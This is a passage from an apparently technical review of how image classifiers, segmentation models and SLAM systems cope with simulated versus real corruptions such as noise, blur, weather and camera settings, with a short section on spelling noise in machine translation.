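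One of the exceptions involved natural images, the YouTube frames of YTBB-Robust, on which the ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise was 4.0 points more accurate than the ordinary one. Training on JPEG compression instead raised accuracy by 6.3 points, possibly because online videos are compressed. Neither gain was consistent across the other natural shifts.

Leave-one-out experiments can also give much better results than Geirhos and colleagues found. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) took 13 corruptions of CIFAR-10 and, for each one, trained a network on the other 12 at the same severity. When impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise, was left out, accuracy on it was 90%, compared with 54% after standard training, though the 12 training corruptions still included two other kinds of noise. When glass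 blur was left out, accuracy on it was 85%, compared with 57%. The two studies differ in their images, severities and mix of distortions, so it is unclear which of these explains the better results. A claim of robustness to unseen corruptions is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the corruptions used in training.

### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why noise training helps on some corruptions and hurts on others. Their explanation relies on the fact that any image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles, from light to dark and back, that it completes across the image.

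Gaussian noise drawn independently for each pixel is white noise, which has the same average power at every frequency. The power of a typical photograph falls roughly as 1/f², so the noise drowns fine detail long before it affects broad shapes. Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the image's power divided by the noise's, is 10,000 at frequency 1:

| Frequency | Image power | Noise power | SNR | Share of weight kept |
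|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The last column comes from a simple case in which the effect of noise training can be worked out exactly. Let a linear model predict a label from a weighted sum of an image's waves, with the weights fitted by least squares, and assume that the strengths of different waves are uncorrelated. If $S_f$ is the image's power at frequency f and $c_f$ is the covariance between that wave and the label, the best weight is $c_f/S_f$. Adding noise raises the variance of every wave by σ² but leaves its covariance with the label unchanged, because the noise is unrelated to the label. The best weight is now

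$$\frac{c_f}{S_f+\sigma^2} \;=\; \frac{c_f}{S_f}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_f}{1+\mathrm{SNR}_f}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR}_f=\frac{S_f}{\sigma^2}$$

The model keeps almost all of the weight it places on broad shapes and half of the weight it places on detail at frequency 100. Doubling σ quadruples the noise power, so the frequency at which the model keeps half of the weight falls from 100 to 50. A deep network is nonlinear, so this formula does not apply to it, but training with noise favors relying less on fine detail for the same reason.

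Depending on broad shapes should help the network against any corruption that mainly damages fine detail, including other kinds of noise and many blurs, but hurt it when the corruption damages the broad shapes themselves. Fog adds a smooth veil to the image, which is a low-frequency change. Reducing contrast is also mainly a low-frequency change. It moves each pixel value x towards the image's mean m, giving m + a(x − m) with a below 1, so the change is −(1 − a)(x − m). Apart from scale and sign, this is the image minus its mean, and most of an image's power is at low frequencies.

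Yin and colleagues tested the idea by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, while the noise-trained network made far fewer at high frequencies and slightly more at the lowest. When they confined random noise to a narrow band around the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

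In a more telling experiment, another network was trained without added noise but with a low-pass filter in front of it, which removed fine detail from every image. If the gains and losses from noise training come from relying less on detail, this network should show a similar pattern.

| CIFAR-10 images | Standard training | Noise training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 92% |
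| Speckle noise | 70% | 92% | 75% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 60% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 88% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 89% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 86% |
| JPEG compression | 80% | 91% | 84% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 82% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 69% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 83% |

Both altered networks gain accuracy on noise and lose it on fog and low contrast. The same trade-off appears on ImageNet, where training with noise raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% but lowered it on fog from 57% to 47% and on low contrast from 44% to 36%. Filtering out only the very lowest frequencies had the opposite effect on ImageNet, raising accuracy on fog to 65% and lowering it on Gaussian noise to 40%.

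How much noise training appears to help depends on the summary score. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, it raises average accuracy by almost six points over standard training but improves mean corruption error only from 100 to 98. Mean corruption error measures the error on each corruption relative to the standard network's, so an increase counts for more where that network makes few errors. In fog, noise training raises the error rate from about 10% to 28%, which gives a corruption error of 280. The large gains on noise barely make up for this and a similar loss on contrast.

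### Results that frequency does not explain

Motion blur does not fit this account well. Like other blurs, it removes fine detail, and the low-pass filter raised accuracy on motion-blurred images from 81% to 86%, but noise training lowered it to 77%. Noise training must therefore have some effect on a network besides reducing its reliance on fine detail.

Training a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog does not necessarily protect it against fog, which suggests that robustness is not only a matter of frequency. Yin and colleagues measured the average strength of the fog corruption at every frequency and trained a network on random noise generated to match. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in fog fell from 96% to 91% at the mildest severity and from 74% to 46% at the strongest.

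Their tentative explanation is that most of the useful information in photographs is at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy but can't easily do without low ones. Consistent with this, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies from the training and test images than when they removed high ones. Another likely factor is that two patterns can have equal power at every frequency and still look quite different. Fog also dims the scene it covers, which added noise doesn't do.

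Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, had more success with a different low-frequency change. They started from a network trained with AugMix, which mixes simple image operations, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Further training on images with altered contrast reduced errors in fog, frost and changed brightness and left the error on clean images at 11.8%. It increased errors on blur but reduced them on some kinds of noise, which is surprising if training helps only within a frequency range. Further training on Gaussian noise and blur cut the average error on corrupted images by more, from 40.9% to 32.5%, but raised the error on clean images to 13.2%.

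They proposed avoiding the trade-off by averaging the predictions of two specialist networks, one for high frequencies and one for low. With the two kinds of further training just described, the pair had an error of 28.4% on corrupted images. Two networks that had each trained on noise, blur and contrast together had an error of 29.0%, and a slightly lower error on clean images. Most of the improvement over plain AugMix therefore came from the added training images and the averaging, and little from specialisation. A penalty that smooths the output of the high-frequency specialist's first layer reduced the pair's error to 25.9%. In a full-size version on ImageNet, the specialists' advantage over an ordinary pair was small on natural shifts, at 0.7 points on ImageNet-R and 1.5 on ObjectNet.

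A single network can also largely avoid the trade-off if its training images are varied enough. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mixture of image operations that its developers had tuned for clean accuracy. They removed the brightness and contrast operations to keep the test fair. The network scored 95% on both fog and low contrast and beat standard training on every corruption except pixelation. It scored 81% on speckle noise, well below the 92% from noise training.

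### Tuning the noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, argued that earlier researchers had underestimated noise training because they used it badly. Unlike Yin and colleagues, they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, kept half of every batch of images clean and used a single noise level. Yin and colleagues added noise to every image and drew its standard deviation at random between 0 and a maximum of 0.4 on ImageNet.

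The best single noise level for training a ResNet-50 was about σ = 0.5. This is heavy noise, with a standard deviation of half the range from black to white, and it pushes almost a third of mid-grey pixel values to the minimum or maximum. The next table shows both groups' ImageNet-C results separately for the three noise corruptions and the other corruptions, with averages calculated from their published figures.

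| Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Clean images | Noise corruptions | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, standard training | 76.2% | 43.3% | 53.5% |
| Yin and colleagues, noise training | 74.3% | 68.5% | 53.7% |
| Rusak and colleagues, standard training | 76.1% | 26.8% | 42.3% |
| Rusak and colleagues, noise training | 75.9% | 58.6% | 47.1% |

In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the gains and losses on the other corruptions cancel out almost exactly. Rusak and colleagues gained 4.8 points on corruptions unlike anything in their training, with almost no loss on clean images. This is good evidence that noise training can help with more than noise, though the gain is small compared with the 32 points on noise itself.

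The absolute figures in the two halves of the table aren't comparable. Yin and colleagues tested nine corruptions besides noise and applied them directly in memory. Rusak and colleagues tested twelve and used the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG-compressed after corruption. The compression could account for part of the 4.8 points, because noise training makes networks more resistant to it. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet tests, noise training raised accuracy on JPEG-compressed images from 66% to 70%.

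Rusak and colleagues showed that the noise level σ matters. When they drew σ from five values between 0.08 and 0.38, accuracy on the other corruptions was 45.2%, about two points lower than with a constant σ of 0.5. They argue that Geirhos and colleagues found no transfer partly because that study's distortions were far too strong.

They also trained a network on speckle noise, whose strength is proportional to each pixel's brightness. Speckle is one of the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning, so the benchmark's rules allow training on it. Accuracy on the whole of ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 46.4%, more than most published methods had achieved. But three of the fifteen test corruptions are closely related to speckle noise, so the network had already trained on something similar to part of the test.

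Rusak and colleagues then replaced Gaussian noise with noise that a small network learns to generate. They alternated between training this generator to find the distribution of pixel noise that causes the most errors and training the classifier on that noise. With this method, called Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), the median amount of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error rose from 75 to 137 on their scale. On the twelve corruptions other than noise, ANT reached 47.7% accuracy, only 0.6 points higher than training with plain Gaussian noise. AugMix was less accurate than both methods on the full benchmark, at 48.3%, but more accurate on the corruptions other than noise, at 50.4%.

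### Similarity between training and test corruptions

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suggested that an augmentation helps most on the corruptions it resembles, even when the two share no code. For example, superimposing shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, so a researcher can exclude motion blur from training and still train on images that closely resemble it.

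To test this they needed a measure of resemblance. They took a network trained with only standard augmentation and used its last hidden layer, the list of numbers $\hat f(x)$ from which it computes its answer. An alteration t is then described by how much it changes these numbers on average:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

An augmentation method produces many different random alterations. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 of them and recorded the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest one:

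$$d = \min_{a}\;\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

They used the distance to the nearest alteration because a few similar training images are enough to keep error low. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. The average distance would have risen steadily as that share fell, wrongly predicting a steady loss of accuracy.

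They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so combinations that came closer to a corruption generally produced fewer errors on it. Distance predicted error poorly on brightness and failed to predict AutoAugment's results on fog.

If much of the progress on ImageNet-C comes from training augmentations that resemble its corruptions, that progress should shrink on a benchmark of dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built such a benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"). They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns of sparkles, and selected the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on the new set as on the old, and they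 fixed the selection before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C̄ | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
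| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of each training image. It performs about as well as ANT and AugMix on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian keeps one-eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps more than half.

Even ANT's 3.8-point gain comes mostly from one of the ten new corruptions, blue noise sample, a scattering of dark pixels much like impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues admit that selecting it may have been a failure of their measure. ANT cut the error on this corruption from 68.6% to 35.8%, which alone contributes 3.3 points to the average. ANT had higher error than standard training on brownish noise (41.0% against 37.5%) and plasma noise (75.5% against 71.7%). Both vary gradually across the image and so have most of their power at low frequencies, where Yin and colleagues' account predicts that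 noise training will do harm.

The new corruptions are probably not harder for all robust models. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose performance does not depend mainly on augmentation. Three had lower error rates on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had error rates at most 1.1 points higher.

ImageNet-C̄ shows how far a gain extends beyond the original benchmark, but its corruptions, such as sparkles and checkerboards, are no closer to a camera's faults than ImageNet-C's are. Mintun and colleagues did not test natural shifts. They do suggest that resemblance between augmented training images and test images could explain why Hendrycks and colleagues found transfer to real images where Taori and colleagues mostly didn't, since the two groups used different datasets. DeepAugment's gain on paintings and cartoons loosely fits this idea, because its distorted images,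 like those pictures, have unusual textures.

### Held-out corruptions in 2025 and 2026

Recent work shows the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar corruptions. Pogoncheff and Beyeler's 2025 networks are one example, though retraining on clean images may also have weakened their robustness. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄ side by side, so readers can compare one intervention's gains on both.

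Early in training, their method compares how the filters in the network's first stage respond to clean and altered versions of the same images. It keeps the half whose responses change least and replaces the others with rearranged copies of that half, such as flipped ones. Training then continues as usual. This is not noise augmentation. The scores below are mean corruption errors, so lower is better.

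| Model or training method | ImageNet-C, before and after | ImageNet-C̄, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| VGG19 | 81.6 → 79.7 | 84.6 → 81.1 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, modern training recipe | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |

Yang and colleagues tested eleven such combinations on the full ImageNet. All eleven improved the score on ImageNet-C, by 3.7 points on average. On ImageNet-C̄ the average improvement was 1.1 points, and four combinations scored slightly worse. The largest loss, 0.6 points, occurred with AugMix, which had one of the largest gains on ImageNet-C.

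Gains aren't always larger on ImageNet-C, the older benchmark. VGG19 gained more on ImageNet-C̄, and ConvNeXt-Base gained about equally on both. Yang and colleagues also tried four smaller models of newer designs on 100 ImageNet classes. One of them, EfficientFormer-L1, got 0.7 points worse on ImageNet-C and 2.9 points better on ImageNet-C̄. Another, MambaOut-Femto, got 2.4 points better on ImageNet-C and 1.6 points worse on ImageNet-C̄.

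## Simulated and real camera noise, blur and weather

In the training experiments above, software added randomly generated noise to finished photographs. In a camera, noise enters when the sensor collects light, and every later processing step changes it.

### From light to image file

Light arrives as separate photons. If a pixel receives N photons on average during an exposure, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N. A pixel that averages 4 photons is typically off by 2, or 50%, and one that averages 81 is off by 9, or 11%. This noise is independent from pixel to pixel, but its strength depends on brightness. At low counts it isn't Gaussian, because a count can't fall below zero.

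When the electronics read out the count and turn it into a number, they add noise of their own that doesn't depend on brightness. If x is the pixel's expected value, from 0 for black to 1 for white, the total variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = a\,x + b$$

Here a is the amount that one detected photon adds to the pixel value, and b is the variance of the readout noise. For example, a = 0.01 and b = 0.0001 describe a photograph taken in very little light, where 100 photons are enough to make a pixel white.

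| Brightness x | Photons expected | Variance | Standard deviation | Noise relative to brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.022 | 56% |
| 0.81 | 81 | 0.0082 | 0.091 | 11% |

No single σ fits both the bright and dark areas. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.022 would have a quarter of the correct strength in the bright area. With σ = 0.091, it would have four times the correct strength in the dark area and be more than twice as large as the signal there.

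This formula describes noise at the sensor, but cameras brighten dark tones before saving an image. The usual curve is close to a square root, which multiplies small differences by 1/(2√x). This factor is 2.5 for the dark pixel and 0.56 for the bright one, so the two standard deviations become about 0.056 and 0.050. A single σ therefore approximates this example's noise fairly well in the finished image. ImageNet-C adds its noise to finished images, so the dependence on brightness is a weaker objection to it than the sensor formula suggests. Camera processing that mixes neighbouring pixels is a bigger problem.

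The first of these is demosaicing. A filter over each sensor pixel lets through only red, green or blue light, and software estimates the two missing colours from the surrounding pixels. In the simplest method, the green value at a red pixel is the average of its four green neighbours. If the noise in each neighbour is independent with variance s², the noise in the average has variance s²/4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each neighbour. The noise is therefore no longer independent between pixels, and one bad reading spreads into a small coloured speck.

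Denoising averages pixels that look alike. It removes much of the variation from one pixel to the next, along with some real texture such as fur, and tends to leave broader blotches. It usually smooths flat areas more than edges, so the remaining noise depends on what is in the picture. Sharpening then increases the difference between each pixel and its surroundings, which amplifies the remaining noise and can add pale or dark rims along edges. Finally, JPEG compression divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding removes weak noise but leaves stronger noise as visible patterns within the blocks.

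After the camera has processed an image, the noise has a larger share of its power at low frequencies than the white noise used in training. Training on noise makes a network rely less on fine detail, which may help less if the camera has already removed the finest part of the noise.

Real blur also differs from simulated blur. An out-of-focus lens or a moving camera blurs the light before the sensor records it, so sensor noise is added after the blur. A software filter instead blurs the image and its existing noise together. Real defocus also varies with distance, whereas ImageNet-C blurs near and far objects equally.

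Software can't imitate every loss of information. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* that later processing can only use the signal the sensor recorded. A photograph darkened on a computer may still hold details that an underexposed one never had. They also describe how the three main ways to brighten a photograph can degrade it: raising the ISO, the sensor's sensitivity setting, can add noise, a slower shutter adds motion blur, and a wider aperture keeps less of the scene in focus. A camera in poor light may therefore produce several faults at once, but ImageNet-C applies them one at a time.

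### Photographs under controlled light and camera settings

Baek and colleagues built a dataset, ImageNet-ES, by physically varying the lighting and camera settings. They displayed 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, on a screen in a dark room. They photographed each one with the ceiling lamps on and off, using automatic exposure and many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. This gave 202,000 photographs.

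To test whether synthetic augmentation helps on such photographs, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on about a thousand ImageNet pictures in several ways. For the last two rows of the table, they replaced half of these pictures with ImageNet-ES photographs from outside the test set.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
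| With simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, half ImageNet-ES | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All augmentations, half ImageNet-ES | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on simulated corruptions by 5.7 points but lowered it on the camera's photographs by 1.3. However, the training set was very small, at a thousand pictures, and another comparison in the same study gave the opposite result. A ResNet-50 originally trained with both methods averaged 61.4% over the manual settings, against 50.2% for an ordinary one. According to the study, the augmented model also had a larger pretraining set, so augmentation may not account for the whole difference. The gain of about six points from training on ImageNet-ES photographs is also hard to generalise, because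 the test photographs came from the same room, screen and camera.

A screen gives off its own light, unlike most objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which avoids this difference by using 192,000 photographs of non-luminous versions of 1,000 Tiny-ImageNet pictures, taken under six lighting arrangements. The table gives average accuracies for 12 models, which scored 90.7% on the original pictures.

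| Dataset | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best fixed manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES | 59.8% | 65.6% | 73.4% |
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 34.2% | 21.4% | 58.3% |

Automatic exposure did worse than a randomly chosen manual setting when the camera photographed images on a screen, but almost 13 points better when it photographed non-luminous pictures. Part of the screen result may therefore come from photographing a bright screen in a dark room, rather than from cameras tuning their exposure badly for classifiers. In both datasets, automatic exposure still did much worse than the best fixed setting.

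General model quality doesn't explain all the differences between models. Two large models, OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g, scored 94.9% and 94.7% on the original pictures but 45.5% and 62.8% on ImageNet-ES Diverse with automatic exposure. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 36.2%, about twice the ordinary ResNet-50's 17.6%. It also beat SwinV2-B, which scored 30.8% despite being almost five points more accurate on the originals. This is some evidence that synthetic augmentation helps with real cameras, though the difference in pretraining may contribute here too.

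For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed real objects instead of existing pictures. They arranged backpacks, cups, keyboards and seven other kinds of object on a plain grey cloth, in light equivalent to an overcast day or twilight, and took 37,558 photographs while systematically varying the camera's settings. Only 2 of 23 classifiers came close to their ImageNet accuracy, and the others lost between 10% and 50%.

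These averages give equal weight to every camera setting, including some that an automatic camera mode would seldom choose because they make the picture almost black or almost white. On photographs within two stops of the best exposure (a stop is a doubling or halving of the light), eight of the ten best classifiers matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy. Some of the accuracy loss was unrelated to the camera. Most models were bad at recognizing mobile phones, because most ImageNet photographs date from before 2009 and show older designs.

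The dataset also includes photographs that look almost the same but were taken with different settings, such as a short exposure at high ISO and a long one at low ISO. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped photographs of the same scene by exposure and counted a group as unstable if the standard deviation of a classifier's results exceeded their mean. Even for the five best classifiers, almost 10% of groups were unstable. If p is the share of correct answers in a group, the condition is √(p(1 − p)) > p, which holds only when the classifier gets some of the group right but less than half. The measure doesn't count a classifier that gets 60% of a group right, although that is also inconsistent, so inconsistency is probably more common than the measured rate.

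One of the most robust models, a large ConvNeXt trained on captioned images, scored over 70% even on nearly black and nearly white photographs. Its developers augmented the training images only with random cropping and erasing. Kotseruba and Tsotsos link its performance to its training data, a subset of LAION, which they found had more varied exposures than other datasets. A classifier can therefore become robust to bad exposure without any synthetic corruption in training.

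### Simulated and real weather

The largest comparison for weather is in semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, on two sets of images. The first was Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions applied at severity 3. The second was ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets in real fog, rain or snow, or at night.

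Each model's score is its mean intersection over union. For each class, the number of pixels that both the model and the correct map assign to that class is divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, and the results are averaged over the classes. The table shows how well scores on simulated data predict scores on real data across models.

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation r | r² |
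|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.58 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.75 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.46 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 0.07 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that simulation is a reliable proxy and that researchers no longer need to collect images with real shifts. They add that this doesn't hold for every type of corruption.

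The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because these are correlations between raw scores, which general model quality can drive here as it can for classifiers. Suppose that model i has a general quality qᵢ, and that its two scores are

$$s_i = q_i + u_i, \qquad r_i = q_i + v_i$$

where u and v are specific to simulated and real weather, have the same variance and are unrelated to each other and to q. The correlation between the two scores is then

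$$\mathrm{corr}(s,r) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

If the variance of q is three times that of u, the correlation is 0.75, almost exactly the published figure, even though resistance to simulated weather does not help in real weather.

Measuring effective robustness would largely correct for this. So would a partial correlation, which removes the part of each score that a straight line in clean accuracy can predict. If clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.8 with both scores (an invented value), the partial correlation would be

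$$\frac{0.759 - 0.8\times 0.8}{1-0.8^2} \approx 0.33$$

With correlations of 0.5 instead of 0.8, it would be 0.68, so the claim depends heavily on how well clean accuracy predicts the two scores. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, reports some correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under the worst corruption on a different dataset. There are exceptions, so clean accuracy is unlikely to explain all of the 0.759 correlation. But the paper also reports that models built on transformers, a newer type of network, withstand corruption much better than older convolutional ones. If the models on Cityscapes fall into the same two groups, much of the 0.759 could come from the difference between the groups. A developer choosing between two transformers would then learn less from simulated scores than the correlation suggests.

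In the other rows, physical resemblance is not a very good guide to how well a simulation predicts real performance. Simulated frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the scene, predicted performance in real fog much better than simulated fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that simulated frost and real fog may affect models in similar ways. Frost may also simply be a better test of general quality. The poor result for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

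Someone choosing among existing models just wants a good one, so it doesn't matter whether a correlation comes from general quality. But the clean test set might have led to the same choice without any simulation. The correlations also can't show whether training on simulated snow would help in real snow, because the study doesn't compare versions of one model with and without such training.

### Real blurry photographs

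Hendrycks and colleagues compared versions of one model on real and simulated blur. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes, which they called Real Blurry Images. They compared errors on these photographs with the average error on ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error, clean ImageNet | Error, simulated blur | Error, real blur |
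|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| With speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| With DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| With AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

The methods rank in nearly the same order on simulated and real blur. The best method, DeepAugment with AugMix, had a slightly higher error rate than standard training on clean images but a 7.0-point lower error rate on real blurry ones, so higher general accuracy can't explain its result. This is better evidence of transfer than the correlations on driving scenes, because accuracy on real blur improved while the network's architecture and clean accuracy barely changed.

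Methods that reduced error on simulated blur also reduced it on real blur, but by much less. The same two methods cut the error on simulated blur by about 20 points, almost three times the reduction on real blur. AugMix and pretraining had almost equal error on clean images, but AugMix's error was 5 points lower than pretraining's on simulated blur and only 0.4 points lower on real blur. Each error rate on real blur comes from 1,000 photographs and is accurate only to within about three points, so the 0.4-point difference could easily be chance.

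A change of camera can have little effect on a classifier's accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network on StreetView shopfront pictures from the camera system used in training and from an older one. Its error rate rose from 27.2% with the training system to 28.6% with the older one. With AugMix, the error rate also rose by 1.4 percentage points, from 26.6% to 28.0%.

### Camera tracking

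Simulated corruptions can also mislead engineers choosing between two systems. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) estimates a camera's path from its video while mapping the surroundings. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) tested three SLAM systems on a driving video with 115 versions of simulated damage. They measured how far the estimated path strayed from the true one and mainly compared two neural-network systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM.

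Whether DPVO or DROID-SLAM was more accurate depended on the type of simulation. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons using ordinary image corruptions such as blur and noise. DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 comparisons using corruptions that account for scene depth or camera behavior, and in 14 of 15 using combinations of two effects.

Thomas and colleagues then matched the three combinations with real recordings of driving in similar conditions.

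| Simulation | Smaller error in simulation | Real condition | Smaller error in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 18.0 m | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM, by 16.4 m |
| Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 2.3 m | Winter morning | DROID-SLAM, by 5.2 m |
| Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 5.5 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO, by 10.9 m |

Two matches out of three is weak evidence, since coin tosses would produce at least two matches half the time. The real recordings also came from different routes and a different camera, and the route alone can change which system is better. On undamaged videos, DPVO was much better on one route and DROID-SLAM on another. Thomas and colleagues ran each simulated condition only once, on a single route, and acknowledge that this limits how far the results generalise.

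They recommend using simple image corruptions for broad screening and more physically structured ones for closer tests. That is sensible in general, but the evening recording is an exception. DPVO won on the real recording, and it also won at every severity they tested when they changed only the brightness or only the contrast. In the more elaborate simulation, another system won.

Severity also predicted difficulty poorly. In simulated rain that accounted for depth, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 metres at the mildest severity to 87.9 at the strongest. The third system, ORB-SLAM2, often returned no usable path, most consistently under Gaussian noise, impulse noise and snow. The two neural systems always returned a path, even when it was more than 100 metres off. Averaging the error only over returned paths would hide this difference, which matters when a vehicle can switch to another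 sensor only if it detects a failure.

### Spelling errors in translation

A similar gap between simulated and natural noise appears in text. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained a network to translate French talks into English and tested it on misspelt French. Their synthetic errors included scrambling all the letters in a word and replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Their natural errors were real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit histories. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

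| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled words | Keyboard slips | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled words and keyboard slips | 39.2 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |

Training on both kinds of synthetic error almost eliminated the harm from those errors but improved results on human errors by only 1.3 points. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the human errors in their German data to find out why. About a third came from spelling a word as it sounds, such as dropping the silent "t" from "trotzdem", and another third were missing letters, neither of which the synthetic methods produce.

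The score of 36.0 probably exaggerates the benefit of training on natural errors. To make the noisy text, Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word for which they had a recorded mistake, about 40% of all words, so the test used real misspellings at an unnatural rate. Some replacements also appeared in both training and testing.

A different mixture of synthetic errors did better. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on four kinds of random letter errors, including inserted letters, recovered about 20% of the BLEU lost to natural errors in Czech and 50% in German. But the same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a test set of Reddit comments with their original errors.

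## Changes of image resolution

Shrinking a sharp image in software can simultaneously remove detail, reduce the number of input pixels the object covers, and alter pixel values in ways specific to the resizing program. Each of these changes can lower accuracy on its own. A classifier may miss a distant car because its headlights have blurred away, because the training images were close-ups, or because the phone app resizes images with a different library from the one the developer used.

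### Lost detail and aliasing

Suppose a row of pixels alternates between black and white (0, 255, 0, 255 and so on). A program can halve the row's width by keeping every second pixel, which makes the new row all 0 or all 255, depending on where the program starts. If it averages each neighbouring pair instead, every new pixel is 127.5, a flat grey. Both methods lose the stripes, because the shorter row has too few pixels to show them. But averaging preserves the row's average brightness, while keeping every second pixel produces a solid black or white surface that isn't in the scene.

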